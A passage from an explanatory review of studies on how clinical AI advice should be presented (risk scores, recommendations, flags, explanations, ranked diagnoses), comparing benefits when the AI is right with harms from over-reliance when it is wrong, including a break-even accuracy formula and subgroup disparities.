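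#### The before-and-after study of scores with recommendations

The team then attached a recommendation to each level of risk, drawing largely on international guidelines. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared a period of usual care with a later period in which anaesthetists saw both the risk and the advice. This time prescribing rose and nausea fell. The reduction in nausea was larger among high-risk patients (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.72).

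| | Risk score alone | Risk score and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Before-and-after study |
| Compared with | Usual care in the same period | Usual care in an earlier period |
| Patients | 11,613, including outpatients | 1,483, all inpatients |
| Preventive treatment | 2.0 times the usual rate (1.6 to 2.4) | 0.5 more treatments per patient at greater risk (0.4 to 0.6) |
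| Odds ratio for nausea or vomiting | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |

If 43% of patients would have been sick under usual care, as in the trial, an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower that to about 31%. The prescribing figures are in different units, so the table does not show which format changed prescribing more. Kappen and colleagues pooled the data from both studies in 2018 and concluded that the version with recommendations had a greater effect on both prescribing and patients.

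### The effort of turning a probability into an action

At the end of the randomised trial, Kappen, van Loon and colleagues interviewed eight of the anaesthetists and surveyed all 57, of whom 53 replied, to find out why the scores had achieved so little (*Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, 2016).

An anaesthetist who sees a risk of 77% in the middle of an operation has to work out how to respond. The hospital had three preventive drugs, and the anaesthetist could also choose an intravenous anaesthetic instead of an inhaled one. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that each drug would cut a patient's risk by about a quarter. If the effects multiply, one drug lowers the 40-year-old woman's risk from 77% to 58%, two lower it to 44% and three to 33%. Someone has to decide which of those risks is acceptable, and whether a particular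 drug is wise for a patient with diabetes.

The anaesthetists described the decision as a matter of feel, and one resident said, "in my mind, I am not actually calculating the risk". Another doctor had used the numbers for a while and then gradually stopped, but could not explain why. Nausea was also a minor concern for them because it is common and unpleasant but rarely dangerous. The researchers concluded that showing only a probability forces doctors to reason slowly through a decision they usually make by intuition, while they are busy with more serious matters.

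Anaesthetists also differed in the level of risk at which they would start preventive treatment. When they joined the trial, the typical threshold was 30% in both groups, but the middle half of answers ranged from 20% to 50% in the group that later saw the scores. At a displayed risk of 35%, some of them would therefore have treated the patient and others would not. A recommendation replaces these individual thresholds with a common one.

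Doctors who had worked with the scores expected to follow a recommendation most of the time if the screen gave one. Those who had not seen the scores thought a recommendation would add little, and the survey found a similar difference in preference. Perhaps doctors notice the difficulty of using scores alone only after some months, though eight interviews are weak evidence for that.

Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the anaesthetists who saw the scores did act on them. But they mostly gave high-risk patients no more than two preventive treatments, when more may have been appropriate. Reluctance does not seem to have been the obstacle, since doctors who were keener on prevention prescribed no more than the rest. A recommendation that states how many treatments to give would address this undertreatment. The doctor would still have to check whether the patient is an exception,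 because the model does not account for the drugs' side effects. Kappen and colleagues call their explanation plausible but not definitive. The trial could also have failed because the model predicted too poorly, or because the drugs work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected groups of earlier trials.

### Did the recommendation reduce the nausea?

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two Utrecht studies, but bias is harder to rule out. Dividing the odds ratio of 0.60 by the trial's 0.97 gives 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.88, calculated from the published intervals.

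The before-and-after study was not randomised, so any other change in the department between its two periods could have produced the result. Kappen and colleagues accept this, but point out that prescribing and nausea both changed most in high-risk patients, which the recommendations should have caused and a general drift in practice would be less likely to cause.

That defence is weaker against another explanation, which they also raise. Of the 42 attending physicians in the before-and-after study, 34 had taken part in the randomised trial and received its results. These physicians had therefore learned that giving somewhat more treatment to high-risk patients had not been enough, which could have led them to treat those patients more heavily with or without advice on the screen. If they received the results before the usual-care period began, this should have raised prescribing in both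 periods and could not by itself explain the difference between them. It could still have made them readier to follow a recommendation. In that case the advice worked, but on doctors prepared by several years of teaching, feedback and disappointing results, and a hospital without that preparation should expect a smaller effect.

The two studies also had different patients. Outpatients, who have a much lower risk of nausea, made up 38% of the risk-score group in the trial, while the before-and-after study had none. When more patients are at high risk, there is more nausea to prevent. But the trial found no clear benefit among its high-risk patients either, so the mix of patients probably explains only a small part of the difference in results.

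The recommendations also set a treatment policy of giving more drugs to patients above certain risks, which makes their effect harder to interpret. Because the drugs work, patients who get more of them should feel less sick, whatever persuaded the anaesthetist. A department rule that every inpatient gets two drugs might have done as well without any model. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues come close to saying this when they conclude that, to eliminate postoperative nausea, a hospital would have to accept more liberal use of the drugs and set lower thresholds for its recommendations.

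The recommendations probably did help, and the anaesthetists' account helps explain why. But the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the randomised evidence from California suggests that it can be very small. Differences between the two settings might explain the different results. The Utrecht anaesthetists had the patient on the table and the drugs to hand, and they made the decision alone, while the Kaiser doctors often had a patient who had come about something else. A trial that randomised anaesthetists to the risk score with or without the recommendation would settle the question for nausea, but the Utrecht team did not run one.

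### What carries over to diagnosis

These studies concern treatment. The Utrecht software was a statistical model with seven inputs, and the Kaiser recommendations came from guidelines. According to the Kaiser paper's review of earlier research, computerised reminders had proved effective in areas including drug prescribing and preventive care, but not in diagnosis.

Converting a probability into a decision is also easier in diagnosis. An anaesthetist who reads "77%" still has to set a threshold and choose among several treatments, whereas a specialist deciding whether a mole is cancerous needs only the threshold. Even that matters little when the probability is near 0% or 100%. The conversion becomes harder again when the diagnosis leads to an action, such as ordering a biopsy. Kappen and colleagues add that a probability alone may be enough where clinicians already reason in probabilities.

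The comparison is more seriously limited because the designers in Utrecht and California were trying to correct undertreatment, so even crude advice that pushed doctors in one direction could do good, whereas a diagnosis can be wrong in either direction. Software that makes clinicians say "cancer" more often will catch some tumours they would have missed, but it will also raise false alarms about harmless moles. Whether accuracy improves depends on how often the advice is right and what clinicians do when it is wrong. Most of the trials behind the case for recommendations measured compliance, and higher compliance is weak evidence of better accuracy.

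The finding about thresholds is easier to apply elsewhere, because a hospital can check it before choosing a format. It can ask its radiologists at what probability of cancer they would call a patient back for more tests. If their answers vary as widely as those of the Utrecht anaesthetists, a risk score without a recommendation will lead to different decisions about the same scan.

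## What each format costs when the AI is wrong

The main argument for withholding recommendations is that wrong ones can do harm, but trials that measure compliance with recommendations show little about that harm. Much of the evidence comes from outside medicine, and several of the aids that researchers treated as information already included a diagnosis.

### Pilots and ice

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The status display showed whether the ice was on the wing or on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the tail), and the command display also showed what to do about it. The researchers made both displays wrong on some approaches.

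Both displays helped pilots handle icing when the displays were right. When they were wrong, pilots using either one did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop was larger with the command display. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes the harm mainly to pilots who followed the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. It reports a similar pattern in a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on command-and-control decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best one.

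Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Requiring perfection is too strict, because a command display that gave harmful advice on one flight in a thousand could still prevent far more mistakes on the other 999.

The status display also named the kind of icing, which is a diagnosis, and a doctor whose task was to diagnose would take that as a recommendation. The experiment therefore supports showing a diagnosis without a treatment more than it supports withholding the diagnosis. It also shows that wrong output can do harm even when it doesn't include an instruction.

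### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, as in "the higher the tree, the harder it falls." Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the aids in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked people's performance with each, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the aid worked (0.51) and worse performance after it broke down (−0.34). They defended the effect six years later in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation").

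Six of the experiments compared aids that only analysed information with aids that also selected an action, roughly the difference between an information display and a recommendation. The trade-off looked much steeper in these experiments, at 0.68 and −0.90. But the −0.90 appears to average only two experiments, both by Manzey's group. The method also used only the order of the results, so it cannot show the size of any effect.

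"Broke down" meant that the aid stopped working and people had to manage without it, as they would in a hospital software outage. The meta-analysis counted following a wrong diagnosis separately, under awareness of the situation, where the link with automation was weaker (−0.29).

Manzey and colleagues tested both kinds of failure in one experiment. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule, where valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. One group of 14 worked without an aid. The second group had an aid that named the fault. The third group's aid also listed the steps to take, and the fourth group's aid carried out those steps once the student confirmed them. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis against the system's readings.

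The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly. On those faults, students with the aid were right nearly 100% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without it. Students with the most automated aid were the fastest, taking 21 seconds per fault compared with 28 for the other two aided groups.

When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, six of the 14 students whose aid only named the fault followed it, as did seven of those who also received a list of steps and five of those with the most automated aid. The differences between these groups could be due to chance. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. When the researchers later took the aid away, every group could still diagnose faults, but the students who had used the most automated aid were the only ones who failed to improve at controlling the system by hand.

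All three aids named the fault, so for a diagnostic decision all three gave a recommendation. Adding treatment advice to a wrong diagnosis did no further detectable harm, although groups of 14 may have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. The large difference was between students who had seen a wrong diagnosis and those who had worked from the readings alone. This comparison is closer to a doctor's choice between a recommended diagnosis and an information display than the comparison of the pilots' two displays is, although nobody had organised the readings for the unaided students.

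#### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who caught the error slowed down when a reading did not fit, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation straight after a wrong diagnosis and asked what the students had just seen. Eleven had followed the aid, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the screen had shown a much lower one. So a hospital that puts the patient's facts beside a recommendation, or relies on an explanation as a safeguard, cannot assume that clinicians who look at the evidence will notice when it contradicts the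 AI.

#### Students and experts

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing unfamiliar tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not test what happens when an aid is wrong, because a plant valve failed while the operators' aid kept working. They also thought eight crews per condition might be too few. But they conceded that their own meta-analysis included few experts in realistic settings, and that the size of the effect there is still uncertain.

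### Biased advice on a crisis line

Adam and colleagues tested how the wording of wrong advice affected clinicians, although the task was to choose between sending medical help and sending the police, not to make a diagnosis. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts. Each person read eight summaries of calls about a man in a mental-health crisis and was told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each reader, the researchers randomly described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and as Muslim or with no stated religion, but kept the emergency the same.

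One group decided without AI. The other four saw output from a biased or an unbiased AI, worded either as a recommendation or as a flag for risk of violence. To make the biased version, the researchers retrained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences. The retrained model suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians, with 95% confidence intervals. In the first two rows, a ratio above 1 means that clinicians called the police more often for that group of men. In the last row, it means that they did so more often when the AI suggested it.

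| Clinicians' group | African-American v Caucasian | Muslim v no stated religion | AI suggested police v did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (102 clinicians) | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) | – |
| Unbiased recommendation (87) | 0.72 (0.50 to 1.04) | 0.98 (0.67 to 1.44) | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) |
| Biased recommendation (90) | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) |
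| Unbiased flag (80) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.41) | 1.01 (0.70 to 1.47) | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) |
| Biased flag (79) | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |

Without AI, clinicians showed no detectable bias. Biased recommendations raised the odds that they would call the police by about half, both for African-American men and for Muslim men. Clinicians did not follow biased flags, and the flags produced no detectable bias. Clinical training gave no clear protection, since non-experts showed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 1.55 and 1.72 after biased recommendations and no detectable bias after flags.

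Clinicians also followed the unbiased AI less when it flagged a call (1.57) than when it made a recommendation (2.74), so a format that makes bad advice easier to ignore can do the same for good advice.

Dividing the odds ratio for recommendations by the odds ratio for flags shows how much the wording mattered (intervals are calculated from the published ones). Clinicians followed the biased AI far more when it made recommendations, with a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.8 to 6.0). For the unbiased AI the difference was smaller and could be chance (1.7, 0.95 to 3.2). Racial bias was also greater after recommendations than after flags, but the interval includes no difference (1.4, 0.8 to 2.4). The evidence that flags reduced racial bias is therefore weaker than comparing "significant" with "not significant" suggests. The evidence that they reduced religious bias is somewhat stronger (1.9, 1.1 to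 3.3).

It is also unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased AI's flags but not the biased AI's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased AI proposed calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable, and that a flag left them free to act on that doubt. Clinicians who received the same suggestions as recommendations did not act on any such doubt. There was also a small difference between the formats besides wording. When the AI favoured medical help, the recommendation groups saw advice to send it, while the flag groups saw no flag.

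The researchers also stated each man's race openly, which may have put readers on guard against prejudice when a name or an accent would not have. They measured bias and agreement with the AI but not accuracy, so the results cannot show which format led to more correct decisions. They also did not test an information display, since a flag for violence is a risk category.

### The break-even rule

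A recommendation helps in some cases and harms in others, so the choice depends partly on how often the AI is right. Call that probability r. Let c be clinicians' accuracy after right advice, w their accuracy after wrong advice, and b their accuracy with information alone. Over many cases, their accuracy with recommendations is

r × c + (1 − r) × w

Recommendations win when this is greater than b. Subtracting w from both sides gives r × (c − w) > b − w. As long as clinicians do better after right advice than after wrong advice, dividing by c − w gives

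r > (b − w) ÷ (c − w)

In an invented example, clinicians get 70% of cases right with information alone, 85% after a correct AI recommendation and 45% after a wrong one. Recommendations would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right in more than 62.5% of cases, calculated as (0.70 − 0.45) ÷ (0.85 − 0.45).

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy with recommendations | Accuracy with information alone | Difference in points |
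|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 70% | −5 |
| 62.5% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | +5 |
| 90% | 81% | 70% | +11 |

The break-even point for AI advice, the share that must be right for gains to offset losses, has the same form as the threshold for transfusing the injured girl. It is the loss from wrong advice divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from right advice. Wrong advice loses 25 points and right advice gains 15, so the break-even point is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. If right advice gained only two points, because clinicians ignored most of it or already knew the answer, the break-even point would rise to 25 ÷ 27, or about 93%, and a fairly accurate AI could do more harm than good.

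Experiments on detection aids fit the idea of a threshold, although they compared an aid with no aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved detection, but the 60% aid did not.

#### Where the simple rule misleads

The calculation above assumes b is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, but the AI may make its mistakes on cases that clinicians also find hard. Suppose that, with information alone, clinicians would correctly diagnose 75% of the cases the AI gets right and 55% of those it gets wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, they still average 70%. But right advice now raises their accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 10, so the break-even point falls to 50%.

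If the AI makes its mistakes on cases that clinicians find easy, it has to be right more often for its recommendations to break even. If the information-only group scores 65% on cases where the AI would be right and 85% on cases where it would be wrong, instead of 75% and 55%, its average is still 70%. But right advice now adds 20 points and wrong advice takes away 40, so the AI has to be right 67% of the time. Researchers can find out which situation applies only by scoring the information-only group separately on these two sets of cases.

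The value of w can also vary with clinicians' experience of the AI. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once before. Whether the aid had been right five or twenty times beforehand made no detectable difference. A department whose clinicians have seen the AI make mistakes during training may therefore have a lower break-even point than one whose training on the same software shows only its successes.

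The rule also counts all mistakes equally. If wrong advice leads a clinician to send home a patient with a heart attack, while right advice mostly saves patients from unnecessary tests, the losses from wrong advice should carry more weight. Counting each loss three times in the original example raises the break-even point to 75 ÷ 90, or 83%.

All of this requires measuring c, w and b in the same clinicians on comparable cases, which few studies do. The trauma experiment could not establish the values of c and w because it detected no difference between clinicians' accuracy after right and wrong recommendations.

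### How often current AI is right

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 language models on 333 cases written by clinicians. In each case, the model questioned a simulated patient, requested examinations and recorded a diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were right in 90.7% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in 66.4%.

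An AI that is right 90.7% of the time would raise the accuracy of the hypothetical clinicians in the earlier example from 70% to about 81%. They would still be less accurate than the AI because they sometimes reject good advice. If the AI were right 66.4% of the time, their accuracy would rise by less than two percentage points.

The same model can score very differently on other cases. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, used 150 simulated primary-care consultations in Polish. Claude Opus 5 gave the reference diagnosis in 74.0% of them, and eight physicians averaged 57.0%. Doctorina, a diagnostic system in the same comparison, scored 82.0%, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

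How answers were marked affected the results as much as which cases were used. When the researchers also accepted a match with the reference list of alternative diagnoses, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.0% and the physicians 85.0%, so the AI's lead shrank from 17 percentage points to five. A hospital that wants to use the break-even rule has to decide what counts as correct advice before it can measure r, then apply the same standard to c, w and b.

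An AI's accuracy can also fall when clinicians use it in a new place. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies, published up to January 2024, of medical AI that had reached clinical use. On average, the AI was right 81.7% of the time and practitioners 77.8%. In the country or city where developers had built the system, the AI scored 82.9% and practitioners 77.3%. Elsewhere, the AI scored 74.1% and practitioners 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer's figure for r is therefore a poor substitute for one measured locally.

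### How a good average can hide harm to one group

Suppose the AI in the invented example is right for 80% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total, and for 50% of the remaining tenth. Overall it is right 77% of the time, well above the break-even point of 62.5%. Recommendations raise clinicians' accuracy from 70% to 77% in the large group but lower it to 65% in the small one. Average accuracy rises by almost six points, so the recommendations would look like a success in a study that reported only the average.

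Even within a single patient group, a model can have high accuracy and still miss most of the people who are ill. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model was right for 89% of men with a high body mass index. But it detected only 10% of those who had the condition (its sensitivity), though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The published averages imply that about 7% of these men had the condition. Among 1,000 of them, the model would find about seven of the 70 who were ill and miss the other 63. Its accuracy would still be high because it would correctly clear most of the 930 who were well.

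A single cut-off can also treat groups differently even when the model ranks patients equally well in each group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. In two hospitals, they found no significant difference between racial groups in how well any model separated X-rays with a finding from those without. But each model used one cut-off for everyone, and some groups had higher scores overall. In one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false-alarm rates between racial groups, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other, 54 did, with a median gap of six.

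The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed findings. A recommendation hides this because the clinician sees "abnormal" and not the score that crossed the threshold. Showing the score would not solve the problem, because a score that runs too high for one group will also cross the clinician's own threshold too often. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before anyone retrains the model.

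In the review by Chen and colleagues, AI outperformed practitioners for White and Asian patients (82.0% versus 78.1%), but there was no detectable difference for Black and multiracial patients (79.7% versus 79.2%). In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7% and practitioners scored 82.2%, but there were too few studies to rule out chance. The racial figures are rough because the reviewers inferred race from a patient's country when a study didn't report race.

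### When the information display is wrong

An AI display can mislead its users even when it makes no recommendation. The pilots did worse with a wrong status display than with no display, and a clinician who reasons correctly from a wrong blood pressure reading can still reach the wrong diagnosis.

Some of these errors also affect some groups more than others. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a test in which five commercial speech-recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The test did not involve medical software, but a display that took its facts from similar transcripts of patients' speech would contain more mistakes about Black patients, even if it never suggested a diagnosis.

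Missing facts may be harder to catch than wrong ones. A clinician can compare a recommendation with the findings on the screen, but the screen won't show that nobody asked about a symptom. Fang and colleagues measured how often language models collected the information that the clinicians who wrote the cases considered necessary. Claude Opus 5 raised 89.9% of the essential history topics but completed every required step, such as retrieving a record or ordering a test, in only 44.1% of cases. GPT-5.3-codex gave the right diagnosis in 84.4% of cases but completed the required steps in only 8.7%.

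These models were better at naming the diagnosis than at assembling the evidence for it. A hospital that used one to interview patients and showed clinicians only its summary might be withholding the diagnosis, the more reliable part of the output. The problem should be smaller for a display that organises an existing record, because the AI does not have to decide what to ask. Also, some of the required steps were actions, such as referrals, that an information display would not include.

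A recommendation based on the same faulty data adds another danger, because the display will seem to confirm it. Suppose the injured girl's systolic pressure on arrival is 82 but the software records it as 102. The display shows a slight improvement on the ambulance reading of 98, and the software recommends against transfusing. A team leader who checks the advice against the display will find that they agree, and can catch the mistake only from a source outside the software, such as the bedside monitor or the child's pale skin.

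The break-even rule can account for these errors if researchers measure b with the display's real faults left in. An overall accuracy of 70% with information alone might combine 72% accuracy when the display is sound with 52% in the one case in ten when it is wrong or incomplete. If the researchers corrected every display before the experiment, they would use 72% in the formula. In the invented example, that would raise the break-even point from 62.5% to 67.5% and make information displays look safer than they are.

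## What to show beside a recommendation: explanations, ranked lists and similar cases

A hospital that shows AI recommendations also has to decide whether to show anything beside them, such as the AI's reasons, a list of alternative diagnoses, a heat map or pictures of similar cases. The break-even rule offers a way to judge these additions. A good addition raises clinicians' accuracy both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. An addition that only makes the advice more convincing raises accuracy when the advice is right but lowers it when the advice is wrong.

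Most experiments on what to show beside a recommendation compare one recommendation screen with another. Many also measured how people did with no AI, but none of the main ones tested an information display without the recommendation. A hospital can therefore use these experiments to help design a recommendation screen, but not to decide whether to have one.

### Explanations make wrong advice more convincing too

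In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan. In each of 15 written cases, the students had to choose the right drug from five. They first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. A randomly chosen half also saw written reasons for the advice. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, and the students averaged 62% on similar questions without its advice.

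Accuracy in this experiment means the average probability that students assigned to the right drug. After right advice, accuracy was 87.4% without an explanation and 93.7% with one. After wrong advice, it was 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one. Right advice was much more common, so explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall.

The students' first choices show who gained and who lost.

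| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Across all the students, the AI had to be right in 44% of cases, or 4.9 ÷ (4.9 + 6.3), for adding an explanation to break even, and this AI was right far more often than that. The break-even point was about 9% for students who had started with the wrong drug and 96% for those who had started with the right one, because they had almost nothing left to gain. A hospital can't show explanations only to clinicians whose first choice is wrong, since nobody knows at the time who they are.

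Explaining the AI's advice only when it was right would have produced a gain of 4.6 points instead of 3.3, but the AI had no way to identify which of its answers were wrong. Khanna and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence as a stand-in for correctness, and estimate that explaining only the answers above the 85th percentile of confidence would do better than explaining everything. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their own results, because a gain of six points on 15% of cases adds only about one point to the average, less than the 3.3 points from explaining everything.

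#### How much should wrong advice move a careful person?

Some of the harm from wrong advice is unavoidable, even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a student thinks drug A has a 60% chance of being right, drug B 30% and the other three combined 10%, and the AI recommends B. The student knows that the AI is right 73% of the time and assumes that its mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong drugs. Bayes' rule then raises B to 82% and lowers A to 15%. If A was the right drug, correct reasoning has still led the student away from it.

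Now suppose the explanation makes the AI seem 88% accurate. B rises to 93% and A falls to 6%. If the student learned nothing new about the patient from the explanation, that extra shift is unjustified.

Khanna and colleagues reversed this calculation to work out how accurate each student must have thought the AI was. After correct advice, students behaved as if the AI were 84% accurate without an explanation and 88% accurate with one. After wrong advice, the figures were 76% and 79%. So students gave the AI too much weight even without explanations, and explanations made them give it still more.

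Explanations still did harm after wrong advice when students were shown the AI's uncertainty. Some students saw one recommended drug, while others saw the top two with a probability for each. After wrong advice, explanations reduced the share students put on the right drug by 6.6 percentage points in the group that saw probabilities and by 3.1 points in the other. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the problem worse, but the difference between those reductions is barely larger than its standard error. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation also still put more on the right drug after wrong advice (11.6%) than students who saw a single explained drug (7.3%). Students who saw probabilities without an explanation put more on it than either group (18.2%), though their accuracy after right advice was somewhat lower.

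#### The same trade-off among lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four formats by asking 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study in August 2026. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI diagnosed ten of them correctly. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. Three of the four groups also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI most, three similar images, or a written explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without AI.

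| Shown with the diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Wrong advice was significantly more harmful with a written explanation than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.035), although the overall differences between formats could be due to chance. Lay people also relied on written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

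The software chose the similar images from those with the same label as its own diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis came with three pictures that seemed to confirm it. Similar cases chosen regardless of label, or shown without any AI diagnosis, would be a different kind of aid.

### Radiologists with one diagnosis, five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from written reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each in their own words. Each case included a short history and one or two CT or MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, the 2023 predecessor of GPT-4o: a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, five ranked diagnoses with a short reason for each, or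 a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | AI accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

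"Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's or the first entry on the list. The ranges cover cases with both sound and faulty AI explanations.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher (3.2 to 16.3) than those who saw a ranked list. The 7.2-point gap was no longer significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and background (p = 0.081).

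#### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning worked because it let radiologists see where the AI had gone wrong. Their figures fit that account when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis, because radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those shown the single diagnosis.

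A simpler explanation is that the reasoning group had better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its wording, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If the group followed that extra correct answer about 90% of the time, it could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gap, which is more than half. The reasoning group still did better after adjustment for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct (odds ratio 1.66, 1.10 to 2.49), so better advice may not explain the whole gap.

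The researchers also looked only at cases where the AI's output was equally good or equally bad in all three formats. Radiologists scored 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list, compared with 77.6% alone, and reasoning had no significant advantage. These percentages come from eight cases, and the AI was almost certainly right in all of them. If the list's first entry had been wrong in one case, and radiologists had followed it as often as they usually followed a wrong first entry, that case alone would have produced about twice as many mistakes as the list group made in total. The comparison therefore shows that the formats performed similarly when the advice was right, but not whether reasoning helps radiologists catch a mistake.

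#### What was wrong with the list?

The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely use ranked lists of possible diagnoses, partly to avoid settling on one too early. In these cases the AI put the right diagnosis first 13 times, second three times, and never third, fourth or fifth. A list of two would have contained the right diagnosis just as often and taken much less reading.

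Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possible diagnoses looks complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of others. In one of their cases, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye and many more in her liver. The cause was a melanoma of the eye. The list began with "metastatic carcinoma" and did not include melanoma, while the step-by-step version named it.

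The size of the problem is uncertain. Some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help, so the figures for following wrong advice overstate the AI's influence. The wrong diagnoses also came from partly different cases in each group: five for the single diagnosis, seven for the list and four for the reasoning. A few wrong diagnoses that were easy to believe in the list group could account for much of the difference. The experiment tested only one list length, and Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit a more accurate AI.

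### Primary care physicians and the bare diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, for whom written explanations came last. Each physician saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and with AI that rose by 21.5 percentage points.

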